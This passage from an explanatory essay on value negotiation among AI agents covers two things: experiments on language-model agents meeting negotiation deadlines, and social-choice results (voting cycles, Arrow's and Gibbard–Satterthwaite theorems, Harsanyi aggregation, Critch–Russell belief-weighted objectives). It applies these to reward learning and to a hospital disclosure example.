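| Six students and two bots | 137 of 144 (95%) |
| Eight bots | 1,250 of 1,250 (100%) |

Some students made changes that could not help them, such as switching to an option they liked less than the one in the lead. In the games without bots, groups agreed 82% of the time when someone made such a change and 89% of the time otherwise.

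The bots' perfect record depends on the default being the worst outcome for everyone. In the hospital example, C would rather have no agreement than "always disclose", so if the other agents supported it, C would have no reason to join them and could let the deadline pass. The voters in this model also can't bargain, so they can't create a compromise that was not on the ballot.

### Language models that run out of time

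Sehgal and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether language-model agents can meet a real-time deadline. Agents playing a hiring manager and a job candidate negotiated seven terms of employment, including salary, location and holidays. Each agent had a secret table showing how many points each option was worth. Either could walk away for an alternative worth 4,500 points.

The agents had 240, 300 or 360 seconds to negotiate. To imitate human conversation, the researchers deducted time for each message at a speaking rate of 150 words per minute. The agents knew this but had no clock. In one version, the prompt gave the total time once, at the start. In the other, each incoming message also included the number of seconds left.

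The table shows how often two GPT-5.1-chat-latest agents reached a deal, with 100 negotiations for each figure in the first three rows.

| Time limit | Limit stated once | Countdown at every turn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 240 seconds | 0% | 8% |
| 300 seconds | 1% | 33% |
| 360 seconds | 11% | 56% |
| All three | 4% | 32% |

The agents accepted more offers with a countdown, but the offers themselves hardly changed. In both versions, the first offers were worth about 20,000 points to the two agents combined, compared with the 9,000 they would get by walking away. After controlling for the time limit and the value of the offer, the researchers found that a countdown multiplied the odds of acceptance by more than six.

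The researchers then replaced the time limit with a limit of five to nine messages. The same model reached a deal in 98% to 100% of negotiations, and all five failures came from an agent choosing to walk away. Under the time limits without a countdown, the agents had exchanged 6.7 messages on average, more than the shortest message limit allowed. They had enough messages to reach a deal but didn't act as if time was running out.

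Sehgal and colleagues caution that the comparison is not exact, because an agent with a turn limit doesn't have to estimate how long its messages take. Still, the comparison suggests that a developer who cares only that the talks end could limit the number of turns instead of the time as a precaution, in both training and use.

### Urgency, reminders and self-tracking

The countdown might help by showing the agents how much time is left or by making the deadline hard to ignore. The researchers tried several alternatives to find out which.

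The first was an urgency cue, the same line at every turn telling the agent that the deadline was approaching and that it should act with urgency. The cue gave no times, but it produced more deals than the countdown. The difference was statistically significant overall and at 360 seconds. So the agents can hurry, but they don't reliably decide to on their own. Both agents saw the cue. If only one had, Rubinstein's model suggests that the other would have got the better terms.

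In May 2026, the researchers tested two changes separately. One reminded agents of the total time at every turn. The other told them to track time before replying, by counting the words so far, converting the count into seconds and working out how much time remained. Each row below compares one change with new runs of the two original versions, because the models' results had drifted since the earlier experiment.

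| Model and change | Limit stated once | With the change | Countdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1, reminder | 40.0% | 47.3% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest, reminder | 2.3% | 6.7% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5-mini, reminder | 19.0% | 16.3% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4.1, self-tracking | 43.3% | 55.7% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest, self-tracking | 1.7% | 35.7% | 23.7% |
| GPT-5-mini, self-tracking | 16.3% | 14.3% | 35.3% |

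The reminder never did as well as the countdown. Self-tracking worked better than the countdown for GPT-5.1-chat-latest, helped GPT-4.1 less, and didn't help GPT-5-mini. When the researchers stopped deducting speaking time, GPT-5-mini closed at least 95% of deals when the time limit was stated once, but only 21% to 60% with self-tracking. An instruction that helps one model can hurt another, so a developer would have to test each model separately.

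### How far the results generalise

The main experiment covered ten configurations of seven models. The first two columns below come from the version with the limit stated once.

| Model | Words per message | Messages per negotiation | Deals, limit stated once | Deals, countdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 106 | 5.8 | 44.7% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 48 | 7.7 | 31.3% | 31.7% |
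| GPT-5-mini | 99 | 3.8 | 12.3% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 93 | 6.7 | 4.0% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5 | 141 | 2.5 | 1.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 216 | 2.7 | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning off | 208 | 2.9 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, medium reasoning | 153 | 3.3 | 0% | 3.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, highest reasoning | 142 | 3.2 | 0% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 49 | 1.9 | 0% | 3.0% |

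The countdown produced a statistically significant improvement in only five of the ten configurations. Six closed fewer than 4% of deals in both versions, so it is hard to judge their sense of time. Sehgal and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have lacked negotiating skill, but its long messages could also explain its low deal rate. All six averaged 3.3 messages or fewer when the limit was stated once, either because they wrote at length or because they spent the time on reasoning. The turn-limit test allowed at least five messages, so it doesn't show whether agents can settle seven issues in three messages.

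The time limits were also very tight. Without the deduction for speaking time, GPT-5.1-chat-latest closed 1% of deals in 30 seconds when the limit was stated once and 84% with a countdown. In 60 seconds it closed 83% without a countdown and 96% with one, and with two minutes or more it approached 100% either way. Agents that negotiate at machine speed from Friday to Monday would have far more time than they needed for a task like this.

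A second scenario, in which a start-up hires an animator, was harder. GPT-5.1-chat-latest closed no deals when the time limit was stated once, and closed deals in at most 5% of negotiations with a countdown. The effect went in the same direction as before, but so few deals are only weak confirmation. The study had no human participants, so it is unclear whether people with the same deadline and no clock would have done better.

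### Newer models and clocks

These models are now old. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, tested three recent ones: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1. They asked each model to work on a task for a set time, from about a minute to 60 hours, and let it check a clock.

| Model | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Typical factor by which runs missed it |
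| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.77 |
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.86 |

Fable 5.1 mostly took as long as the task seemed to need. When the researchers asked the models to spend 16 times as long on the same task, Fable 5.1 worked only 1.9 times as long, while GPT-6 Astra worked 12.1 times as long.

In this test, GPT-6 Astra went over the requested time by more than 5% in 34% of its runs. Most of these overruns were small, which is harmless in a coding task, but in a negotiation an acceptance that arrives a second after the deadline doesn't count. The test did not involve negotiation, though, and working for a full hour is different from finishing within one.

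The clock still helped. When the researchers removed information about time and asked the models how long a finished run had taken, the typical error grew fivefold for GPT-5.6 Sol, 2.5-fold for GPT-6 Astra and 1.9-fold for Fable 5.1. The basic reason, according to *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026), is that a language model observes tokens, the pieces of text it reads and writes, but not the passage of time. Developers can easily give agents a clock, but the results for Fable 5.1 show that a clock doesn't guarantee good timing.

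### Running out of time without running out of compromises

A negotiation can miss its deadline because the agents don't notice the time or because they can't reconcile their interests. The main experiment by Sehgal and colleagues is mostly about the first problem. Good deals were available, the agents proposed them, and a countdown or turn limit often led them to accept. The third premise therefore looks reasonable for agents that have a suitable limit, enough turns and something to gain.

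The second problem could be much harder when the dispute is over moral values. The hiring agents had points for every term, so each could give up a little salary for a better starting date, and their prompts told them to look for such trades. An agent that regards breaking a confidence as wrong may have nothing comparable to exchange. Neither this experiment nor the supply-contract one included such an agent.

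Closing more deals is also not always better. Qwen3-8B without reasoning closed almost a third of its negotiations, but its final offers were worth an average of only about 9,100 points to the two agents combined when the limit was stated once, and 6,500 with a countdown. Walking away would have given them 9,000. In the supply negotiations, the weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19% of cases, despite being told to refuse them.

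A countdown also can't help when no agreement would be good for both sides, as when failed talks would leave C with 5 and S with 7.2. If an urgency cue made them sign one anyway, the hospital would record a successful negotiation even though at least one side would have been better off without the agreement.

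## More than two agents: voting paradoxes, manipulation and coalitions

The fourth premise of the argument for value negotiation is that an agreement among many agents will be stable and hard to manipulate. Two agents can only agree or take their fallbacks. With three or more, some can form a coalition against the others, and the outcome can depend on the order in which they consider the options.

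### Three agents and a voting cycle

Suppose three agents now negotiate the hospital's disclosure rule. C still acts for the patients. F acts for their families, who want a warning when the danger is real and would rather have too many warnings than none. D acts for the doctors, who dislike the threat rule because they could be sued for misjudging a threat. They prefer a rule that requires no judgement, ideally "always disclose". The numbers are again invented.

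| Outcome | Utility to C | Utility to F | Utility to D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never disclose | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Disclose only on a stated serious threat | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| Always disclose | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| No agreement | 2 | 1 | 1 |

If the agents vote on two rules at a time, C and D prefer "never" to the threat rule, C and F prefer the threat rule to "always", and F and D prefer "always" to "never". Each rule loses to another by two votes to one, so the majority's preferences form a cycle even though each agent's ranking is consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) traces this paradox to the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in 1785.

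The agents could still reach a decision by voting on two rules and then putting the winner against the third.

| First vote | Winner of first vote | Final result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Never" against threat rule | "Never" | "Always" |
| Threat rule against "always" | Threat rule | "Never" |
| "Always" against "never" | "Always" | Threat rule |

The rule left out of the first vote always wins, so a chair who knows the agents' preferences can choose the outcome by choosing the order of the votes.

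The economist Duncan Black proved that cycles can't arise if the agents' preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked if we can arrange the options in a line so that each agent likes an option less the further it is from that agent's favourite, in either direction. Morreau (2014), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, points out that Condorcet's example must therefore break this condition. In the hospital's case, each rule is some agent's last choice, so whichever rule we put in the middle of the line, one agent likes it less than the rules at both ends.

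If S, the safety agent from the earlier examples, replaced D, the preferences would be single-peaked and the threat rule would beat both alternatives. So the risk of a cycle depends on whether some agents see a compromise as worse than either extreme. It seems plausible that some would in moral disputes, where a person may object to a compromise as arbitrary or unprincipled.

### How often cycles arise

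*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) estimates how common cycles are among people who compare a language model's responses. When the researchers randomly drew the share of people holding each of the six possible rankings of three responses, about 6% of the mixes produced a cycle.

The probability rises quickly with the number of responses. Liu and colleagues prove that with at least three labellers and n responses, the probability is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. This bound holds if every ranking is equally likely. It also holds in a more flexible model where each response has a weight within fixed limits and labellers tend to rank responses with larger weights higher.

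These models may exaggerate the problem. In the more flexible one, a response with a larger weight beats one with a smaller weight in any large enough group of labellers. So if all the weights differ, the whole population has no cycle, and cycles arise only when a few people are asked about a great many responses. Sana, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms*, say that researchers widely regard uniformly random rankings as highly unrealistic.

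Cycles turn up in real data when the criteria conflict. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats measures such as accuracy, speed and length of output as voters that rank language models. It finds at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a test of general knowledge. But the search covered every set of three models and every set of three of the six measures, so it had many chances to find a cycle in each subject. The result therefore does not show that a typical comparison produces a cycle.

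### What Arrow's theorem forbids

Majority voting is only one way to combine rankings. The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any procedure could turn individual rankings into a collective one while meeting these conditions:

- *Unrestricted domain.* The procedure works for every possible combination of rankings.
- *Social ordering.* The result is always a complete ranking from better to worse. It may contain ties but not cycles.
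- *Weak Pareto.* If every agent prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
- *Non-dictatorship.* No single agent's preferences always become the group's, whatever the others want.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the agents rank those two.

Arrow proved that with at least two agents and three options, no procedure meets all five conditions. Majority voting fails the social ordering condition, as the hospital example shows. The Borda count always produces a ranking, but adding a third option can change how it ranks the first two.

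The theorem shows that every procedure fails for some set of rankings, but it doesn't establish how often or how badly. Sana and colleagues measured this in 1,070 Scottish local elections in which voters had ranked the candidates. They scored five voting rules on how well they avoid two failures, reordering the remaining candidates when one is removed and going against majority preferences. The Borda count did best on both. But the voters cast their ballots under a different system, and some might have ranked the candidates differently if they had known the Borda count would be used.

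Arrow's theorem doesn't directly rule out value negotiation. The theorem applies to procedures that use only rankings, while negotiators can also use the strength of their preferences. Negotiators need to find only one acceptable deal, not a complete ranking of the options.

If C, F and D agree to apply each rule to a third of cases, C gets about 5.7 and F and D get about 5.3 each, all much better than their fallbacks. They can do better still if they care about different kinds of case. Suppose there are three equally common kinds, and each agent puts half its weight on a different one and a quarter on each of the others. If each agent's favourite rule applies to the kind it cares about most, C gets 6.75 and the others get 6.5 each.

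A group can also avoid cycles by ranking one rule above another only when every agent agrees. This leaves the three disclosure rules unranked, so it gives up the complete ranking that Arrow required.

Each of these solutions has a drawback. Counting how strongly agents prefer an option gives them a reason to exaggerate. Trading across issues works only if the issues are negotiated together and the agents' priorities differ. Requiring unanimity lets any agent block a change.

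### Why honesty is hard to guarantee

Suppose the agents vote first between "never" and the threat rule, then between the winner and "always", and C knows how the others will vote. If C votes honestly for its favourite, "never", that option wins the first vote but loses to "always", which is worth 0 to C. If C votes for the threat rule instead, the threat rule wins both votes and C gets 7.

Changing the voting rule won't remove such opportunities altogether. *Strategic Manipulation in Voting* (Endriss, 2024) sets out a theorem that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s. Under this theorem, a strategy-proof voting rule must be a dictatorship if it always picks a single winner from three or more options and lets every option win for some set of votes.

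Replacing rankings with numerical grades doesn't prevent manipulation. Electowiki's *Gibbard's theorem* explains that Gibbard's more general result also covers procedures in which voters grade the options. The result applies to any negotiation with fixed rules and no element of chance. If such a negotiation has at least three possible outcomes and no dictator, for some values an agent's best strategy will depend on what the others do.

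The theorem shows only that some agent can gain from a false report in at least one situation. That situation may be rare, and the agent may not know enough about the others to recognise it. C, for example, needed to know how both F and D would vote.

A choice between only two outcomes avoids this problem. A mediator could therefore propose applying each rule to a third of cases and ask every agent to accept or refuse. No agent could gain by lying, just as when C offered S only the threat rule, but someone would still have to find a good proposal.

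### Vetoes and coalitions

If every agent must consent, the three-way split can pass, but none of the three plain rules can. F refuses "never", D refuses the threat rule and C refuses "always", because each would get less than its fallback.

A veto protects the status quo as well as minorities. Suppose the doctors are comfortable without a rule, so D's fallback is 9.5 instead of 1. No mixture of the rules can give D that much and still give C at least its own fallback of 2, so the talks fail. C and F are left with their fallbacks of 2 and 1, when the threat rule would have given them 7 and 10.

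The problem grows with the number of agents. If a proposal has a 95% chance of satisfying each agent, and the agents' views are independent, then 20 agents will all accept it only 36% of the time.

The hospital could avoid deadlock by letting any two agents impose a rule on the third. But then no deal is safe. Starting from the three-way split:

1. C and D switch to "never", which gives them 10 and 6 and leaves F with 0.
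2. F offers D "always", which raises F to 6 and D to 10 and leaves C with 0.
3. C offers F the threat rule, which raises C to 7 and F to 10 and leaves D with 0.
4. D offers C "never", which raises C to 10 and D to 6, and F is back at 0.

In game theory, the core is the set of outcomes that no coalition can improve on for all its members. Here the core is empty, even if we allow mixtures. We have already seen that for each plain rule, some pair of agents can do better. A mixture would be in the core only if it gave C at least 7, because otherwise C and F would both prefer the threat rule. By the same reasoning, it would have to give F and D at least 6 each. These minimums add up to 19, but no rule or mixture gives the three agents more than 17 in total.

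Trading across issues doesn't remove the danger. In the deal worth 6.75 to C and 6.5 to each of the others, C and D could apply "never" to the cases that F cares about most. C would then get 7.5 and D 8, while F would drop to 1.5.

Making agreements binding would stop the sequence, but the first pair to sign would shut out the third agent. Each agent would have a reason to sign quickly with anyone rather than look for a deal that suits everybody. If every agent must agree, the core contains every efficient deal that gives each agent at least its fallback. Designers have to choose how much deadlock to accept in return for stability.

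### Reward learning as an election

Developers who train language models on human feedback face the same problems, although the annotators never meet. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof of the theorem, mentioned in the first section, that the usual reward model ranks responses as the Borda count does under ideal conditions.

The reward model gives each response y a score r(y) and predicts that an annotator will prefer y to z with probability

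σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Training fits the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as likely as possible. Setting the derivative for each score to zero shows that, at the best fit, each response's average predicted win rate against a randomly drawn alternative equals its average actual win rate. A response with a higher score always has a higher average predicted win rate, so the scores rank the responses by their actual win rates, which are their Borda scores.

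Liu and colleagues give an example in which this order goes against the majority. Applied to the hospital case, two annotators rank "never" first, the threat rule second and "always" third. The other three rank "always" first, "never" second and the threat rule third. The next table compares the annotators' choices with the predictions of the best-fitting reward model.

| Comparison | Annotators who prefer the first | Reward model's prediction |
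| --- | --- | --- |
| "Never" against threat rule | 100% | 82% |
| "Never" against "always" | 40% | 58% |
| "Always" against threat rule | 60% | 78% |

The model correctly reproduces each rule's average win rate, which in both columns is 70% for "never", 60% for "always" and 20% for the threat rule. But it predicts the wrong winner between the two leading rules. Three of the five annotators put "always" first, but a language model trained hard enough on these scores would recommend "never".

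Developers often simplify the data first, recording only which response the majority preferred. Halpern and colleagues note that the reward model then follows a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win. In this example, "always" wins both its contests and comes first.

Neither method can resolve a real cycle. Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, a reward model can match every majority preference if and only if the preferences contain no cycle. If equal numbers of annotators shared the rankings of C, F and D, all three rules would have the same Borda score. The reward model would score them equally, so training would not change the language model's tendencies among them, and the tendencies from its earlier training would in effect be the fallback.

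An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback drops the single score. It looks for a mix of responses that would do at least as well as any other mix in a head-to-head vote. For the cycle, this means using each rule in a third of cases, the same split the negotiating agents could accept. But if one response beats every other, the method always chooses it, however large the minority that objects. If 60 annotators ranked the rules as C does and 40 as S does, it would always choose "never".

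### Near-duplicates and lost unanimity

The Borda count is sensitive to near-duplicates, and language models produce many of them. Suppose a clumsier wording of "never disclose" replaces the threat rule in the example with five annotators. Everyone prefers the clearer version, so the rankings and the numbers in the table stay the same. With only two responses, "always" wins by 60% to 40%. When the developers add the clumsy paraphrase, "never" gets the highest score because it wins every comparison with the paraphrase, even though the annotators' views on disclosure haven't changed.

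Duplicates can matter even if annotators choose between them at random. In the original example with the threat rule, four equivalent versions of "always" would each win 54% of their comparisons, and "never" would win 52%. The winner therefore depends on how many versions of each answer the developers happened to sample.

Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues, which gives less weight to responses that are similar to many others. They report a proof that adding near-duplicates then has little effect on the scores. Developers must still decide how to measure similarity, and a measure based on wording might treat two rules as duplicates even though they differ in one important exception.

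A reward model can even go against a preference that everyone shares. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) treats principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as voters, and builds on a proof by Ge and colleagues that a simple reward model can give the higher score to a response that is worse by every principle.

This can't happen if the model is free to give each response any score. Real reward models also have to score new responses, so changing one response's score changes others. Training then gives priority to the comparisons that most affect the overall fit, and the resulting model may contradict a unanimous preference between two very similar responses. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that more flexible models, including simple neural networks of limited size, can have the same fault. They also show that, for linear reward models,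 a suitable balance of comparisons can prevent it under idealised conditions. These proofs show that such failures can occur, but not how often they occur in real reward models.

Pairwise comparisons also leave out how strongly people hold their preferences, which is the information that lets negotiators escape Arrow's theorem. Halpern and colleagues explain that if each annotator makes only one comparison, an indifferent population can look the same as one split between two passionate halves. They cite work showing that two comparisons per annotator can be enough to distinguish these populations if the annotators' preferences have a suitable structure.

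### Training methods that make honesty pay

Labellers who care about the final model may answer strategically to influence it. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study this behaviour in labellers who know how training works. They prove that two existing methods for combining diverse feedback are not strategy-proof. With one of them, a single labeller can in the worst case destroy almost all the benefit of training by claiming to care strongly about a feature that nobody, including that labeller, really cares about.

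Giving labellers no incentive to lie can also reduce total welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to show that, in the worst case, any strategy-proof method with k labellers achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total welfare, or 10% with ten labellers. Such a method may have to follow one fixed labeller, or always choose between the same two responses, even when everyone else would prefer something different.

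Their own method avoids this limit by adding an assumption. It estimates how much each labeller cares about each feature and takes the median. If three labellers give a feature weights of 1, 3 and 8, the average is 4 and the median is 3. If the third labeller claims 80, the average jumps to 28 but the median stays at 3. The method also allows for uncertainty in the estimates, so it is only approximately strategy-proof. The remaining incentive to lie shrinks as each labeller supplies more suitable data.

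The method's guarantee assumes that a model could achieve any combination of the features within certain limits. That is reasonable for independent features such as tone and length. It fails for confidentiality and safety in the hospital example, because no rule maximizes both. The guarantee therefore does not apply to the kind of conflict for which people propose value negotiation.

Adding chance to a voting procedure can also remove the incentive to lie. In *Manipulation of Schemes That Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) proved that if a procedure is strategy-proof and never picks an outcome when everyone prefers another, it must be a random dictatorship, which draws one agent by lottery and adopts that agent's first choice. An agent has no reason to lie, because its report matters only if it is drawn.

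With C, F and D, random dictatorship gives each rule a one-third chance, which is as good as the split they could negotiate. But it loses the gains from negotiation when the best outcome is a compromise that nobody ranks first. If C and S draw lots, for example, each expects less than the threat rule would give it.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, apply these ideas to models that make many choices between two options. They assume that an agent's utility is a weighted sum of known features and that its welfare adds up across choices. Under these assumptions, the agents can vote separately on every choice, and honesty is the best strategy because each vote has only two options and a false vote on one choice can't help an agent on another. The votes also don't record how much each agent cares, so the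 method is strategy-proof partly because it excludes the trades that negotiators use.

Random dictatorship is a special case of this method. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model with random responses, rather than a separate model for each person, can match its expected effect on everyone's welfare, exactly or as closely as one likes. Ordinary training on pooled feedback already comes close to this if the training questions match those the model will face and the labellers always choose the option they prefer. The model then has the same effect on welfare as if it followed a randomly chosen labeller on each question. This is random dictatorship if each labeller also supplies a fixed share of the answers to every question.

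That is compatible with the finding that a single labeller can ruin training, because the two papers analyse different systems. In the model of Kleine Buening and colleagues, the developer estimates the strength of everyone's preferences and picks the policy with the highest estimated welfare, so a labeller can gain by exaggerating. Wojtowicz and colleagues leave out the estimation step and consider a model that keeps choosing at random. In the pooled version, a labeller's influence is limited to a share of the answers, and claiming to care more doesn't increase that share. A developer that pushes the model towards always giving the highest-scoring response loses this protection.

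Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that random dictatorship does not guarantee any minimum share of the best possible welfare. The worst case is when a few people care intensely about something and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite. The lottery ignores how strongly people care, so it nearly always favours the majority. The loss was limited in their four datasets, which cover kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses. But in the language-model data, with 2,387 annotators, some people were still worse off than if the model had chosen at random.

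To protect such people, the researchers propose setting a minimum level of welfare for each person and choosing the best policy that meets all the minimums. Like a fallback in bargaining, the minimum limits what others can impose, but it also lowers the group's average welfare. It brings back the incentive to exaggerate too, because the method gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below their minimum. Someone who overstates the harm a policy does to them may therefore gain influence over the result.

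## Merging conflicting values into one shared objective

Agents that bargain keep their own values, so they may have to bargain again whenever a new case comes up. They could instead agree on a single goal and give it to one system to pursue from then on. C and S did this in an earlier example, when they adopted an objective that deducts one point for every 30 patients who fall silent and one point for every person hurt. Under fairly mild conditions, any goal that agents could adopt together is a weighted sum of their utilities, as this one is. But the conditions don't determine the weights, and one of the conditions fails when the agents have different beliefs.

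### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, showed that a group's goal must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. His theorem has these conditions:

- Each agent ranks lotteries by expected utility, as C and S do.
- The group's goal also ranks lotteries by expected utility.
- Everyone uses the same probabilities.
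- If all the agents are indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. If some agent prefers one of the lotteries and no agent prefers the other, the group prefers it too.

The hospital's numbers show why the theorem holds. Suppose the clinic could also close, which both agents and the group rate at 0. Let the group's score be 10a for "never disclose" and 10b for "always disclose", and compare two lotteries:

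- 50% threat rule, 50% closure
- 35% "never disclose", 30% "always disclose", 35% closure

Each lottery is worth 3.5 to C and 3 to S. Both agents are indifferent between the two lotteries, so the group must be too. The second lottery scores 3.5a + 3b, so the threat rule by itself must score twice that, or 7a + 6b. This is a times C's utility plus b times S's utility. A similar comparison works for any other outcome.

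In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) show that if an AI system acts for several principals who have the same beliefs, a policy is Pareto-efficient exactly when it maximises some fixed weighted sum of their utilities.

The theorem rules out a bonus for equality. Suppose the hospital can choose between a rule that is worth 5 to each agent and a single coin toss between "never" and "always" for all cases. Both agents are indifferent, so the group can't prefer the equal outcome, even though the toss will leave one side with nothing. The forum post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to the goal of a future AI system serving humanity. It calls the axioms "extremely rudimentary" and recommends giving up the equality term rather than any of them. But someone who cares about the outcome of the toss has a reason to reject the last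 condition, which depends only on what each agent expects beforehand.

### The dispute over weights

In the hospital example, choosing the weights means deciding how many silenced patients count as much as one person hurt. C and S used 30, but other numbers lead to different rules.

| Silenced patients that count as much as one person hurt | Rule with the highest score |
| --- | --- |
| Fewer than 15 | Never disclose |
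| Between 15 and 52.5 | Disclose only on a stated serious threat |
| More than 52.5 | Always disclose |

C wants a number below 15 and S wants one above 52.5, so they are bargaining again. The stakes are higher than before because the number will also determine the outcome of every later case.

A weighted sum also can't reproduce every deal the agents might make. When S's fallback rose to 5 in the earlier example, the Nash solution was to disclose automatically in 23% of cases and apply the threat rule to the rest. No exchange rate makes that mixture the only best option. At exactly 52.5, all mixtures of the two rules score equally on the shared goal, and at any other rate one of the three plain rules scores highest. C and S would have to specify the 23% separately.

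Equal weights don't settle the dispute, because the agents' utilities have no common scale. In *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Mononen notes that critics have called Harsanyi's weights meaningless because the theorem doesn't separate an agent's weight from the scale of its utilities. Mononen shows that one can often identify both uniquely if people's preferences depart from expected utility theory. This result doesn't apply to C and S, whose preferences follow that theory.

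The agents could adopt a convention, such as rescaling everyone's utilities so that the best and worst options are equally far apart for each agent. In the hospital example, these options are already at 10 and 0 for both agents. Suppose someone adds the option of publishing every patient's file, which is worth −50 to C and 0 to S. C's range grows from 10 to 60, so the convention divides C's weight by six. The shared objective then selects "always disclose", although nobody wanted to publish the files. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss this problem for conflicting moral theories and suggest measuring the range or variance over Pareto-efficient options only. This would remove the distortion here, but the agents would still have to accept equal ranges as the convention.

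Harsanyi thought the weights could have an objective basis if we had enough facts about the individuals. That is plausible if the utilities measure welfare, because we can learn how much a breach of confidence distresses patients. It is less clear what fact could settle how much confidentiality matters for its own sake.

### Principals with different beliefs

Critch and Russell show that a fixed weighted sum can be a bad goal for principals who disagree about the facts. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. The robot will see the cake before dividing it.

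| Policy | Alice expects | Bob expects | Result if red | Result if green |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Split the cake evenly | 20 | 20 | (20, 20) | (20, 20) |
| Red: all to Alice. Green: all to Bob | 27 | 27 | (30, 0) | (0, 30) |

The second policy is in effect a bet on the colour. Each principal expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer it to the even split.

A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum can't carry out this bet. Let r be the weight on Alice's utility and 1 − r the weight on Bob's. Giving Alice everything scores 30r, giving Bob everything scores 30(1 − r), and splitting the cake scores 20. The robot therefore gives Bob the cake if r is below 1/3, splits it if r is between 1/3 and 2/3, and gives it to Alice if r is above 2/3, whatever the colour. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3 two options tie, and the robot could use the colour to choose between them, but one of the two is always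 the even split, so no value of r lets it give the whole cake to Alice in one case and to Bob in the other.

Before the robot sees anything, an efficient policy does maximise a weighted sum of what Alice and Bob each expect. But Alice's expectation gives a weight of 0.9 to what happens after the robot sees red, and Bob's gives it a weight of only 0.1. When the robot sees red, it should therefore count Alice's utility nine times as heavily as Bob's, if they started out equal. In general, after observing o, the system should choose the action that maximises

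w₁ × P₁(o) × E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂ × P₂(o) × E₂[U₂ | o].

Here w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights, P₁(o) is the probability that principal 1 originally gave to the observations, and E₁[U₁ | o] is the utility that principal 1 would now expect from the action. The system uses each principal's own beliefs to judge what is good for that principal and shifts weight towards whoever predicted the observations better. Critch and Russell prove that a policy is Pareto-efficient if and only if it follows this rule for some starting weights. If the principals have the same beliefs, as in Harsanyi's case, the probabilities are equal and the weights never change.

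Alice and Bob prefer the bet only if they disagree strongly enough. If Alice were only 60% sure of red and Bob 60% sure of green, each would expect 18 from the bet and would prefer to split the cake. The formula gives the same result, because Alice's weight after a red cake would be 0.6, below 2/3.

The theorem doesn't determine the starting weights, so Alice and Bob still have to bargain over them. It also assumes that each knows the other's beliefs and still doesn't want to change their own. By Aumann's theorem, that can happen only if they started from different priors.

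### Should bad forecasters lose influence?

The main argument for shifting weights is that it makes sharing a system more attractive. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two nations that could build a powerful AI system together. If they can't agree on its policy, each may build its own system, and the resulting race would leave both with less time for safety. Similarly, if Alice and Bob could each get 22 by buying separate robots, they would both refuse a shared robot that splits the cake but accept one that settles their bet.

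However, both principals expect to gain only because they disagree. The bet is better than an even split for Alice only if the chance of red is above 2/3, and for Bob only if that chance is below 1/3, so no single probability makes the bet better for both. Their agreement on the policy is therefore weaker evidence that the policy is good than it would be if they had the same beliefs.

The effect on values can also be drastic. Suppose C and S share the hospital assistant with equal starting weights. C thinks 10% of patients who make vague threats will hurt someone, and S thinks 30% will. For simplicity, assume their utilities for the three rules stay the same whatever happens. Each such patient who hurts no one multiplies C's weight relative to S's by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29. Each one who does hurt someone triples S's weight relative to C's.

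The threat rule has the highest score only while C's weight is between 4/7 of S's and twice S's. The assistant switches to "always disclose" if the first patient is violent, and to "never disclose" if the first three are harmless. After 100 patients, ten of them violent, C's weight would be more than 100,000 times S's, and the assistant would practically ignore safety whenever it conflicted with confidentiality.

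If S's forecasts were wrong, the hospital should trust them less, but better forecasts from C don't show that confidentiality matters more than safety. The rule also counts every observation, including those unrelated to the dispute, just as the cake's colour was unrelated to how much Alice and Bob like cake. So S could lose influence over disclosure because it was wrong about how many patients would arrive on Monday.

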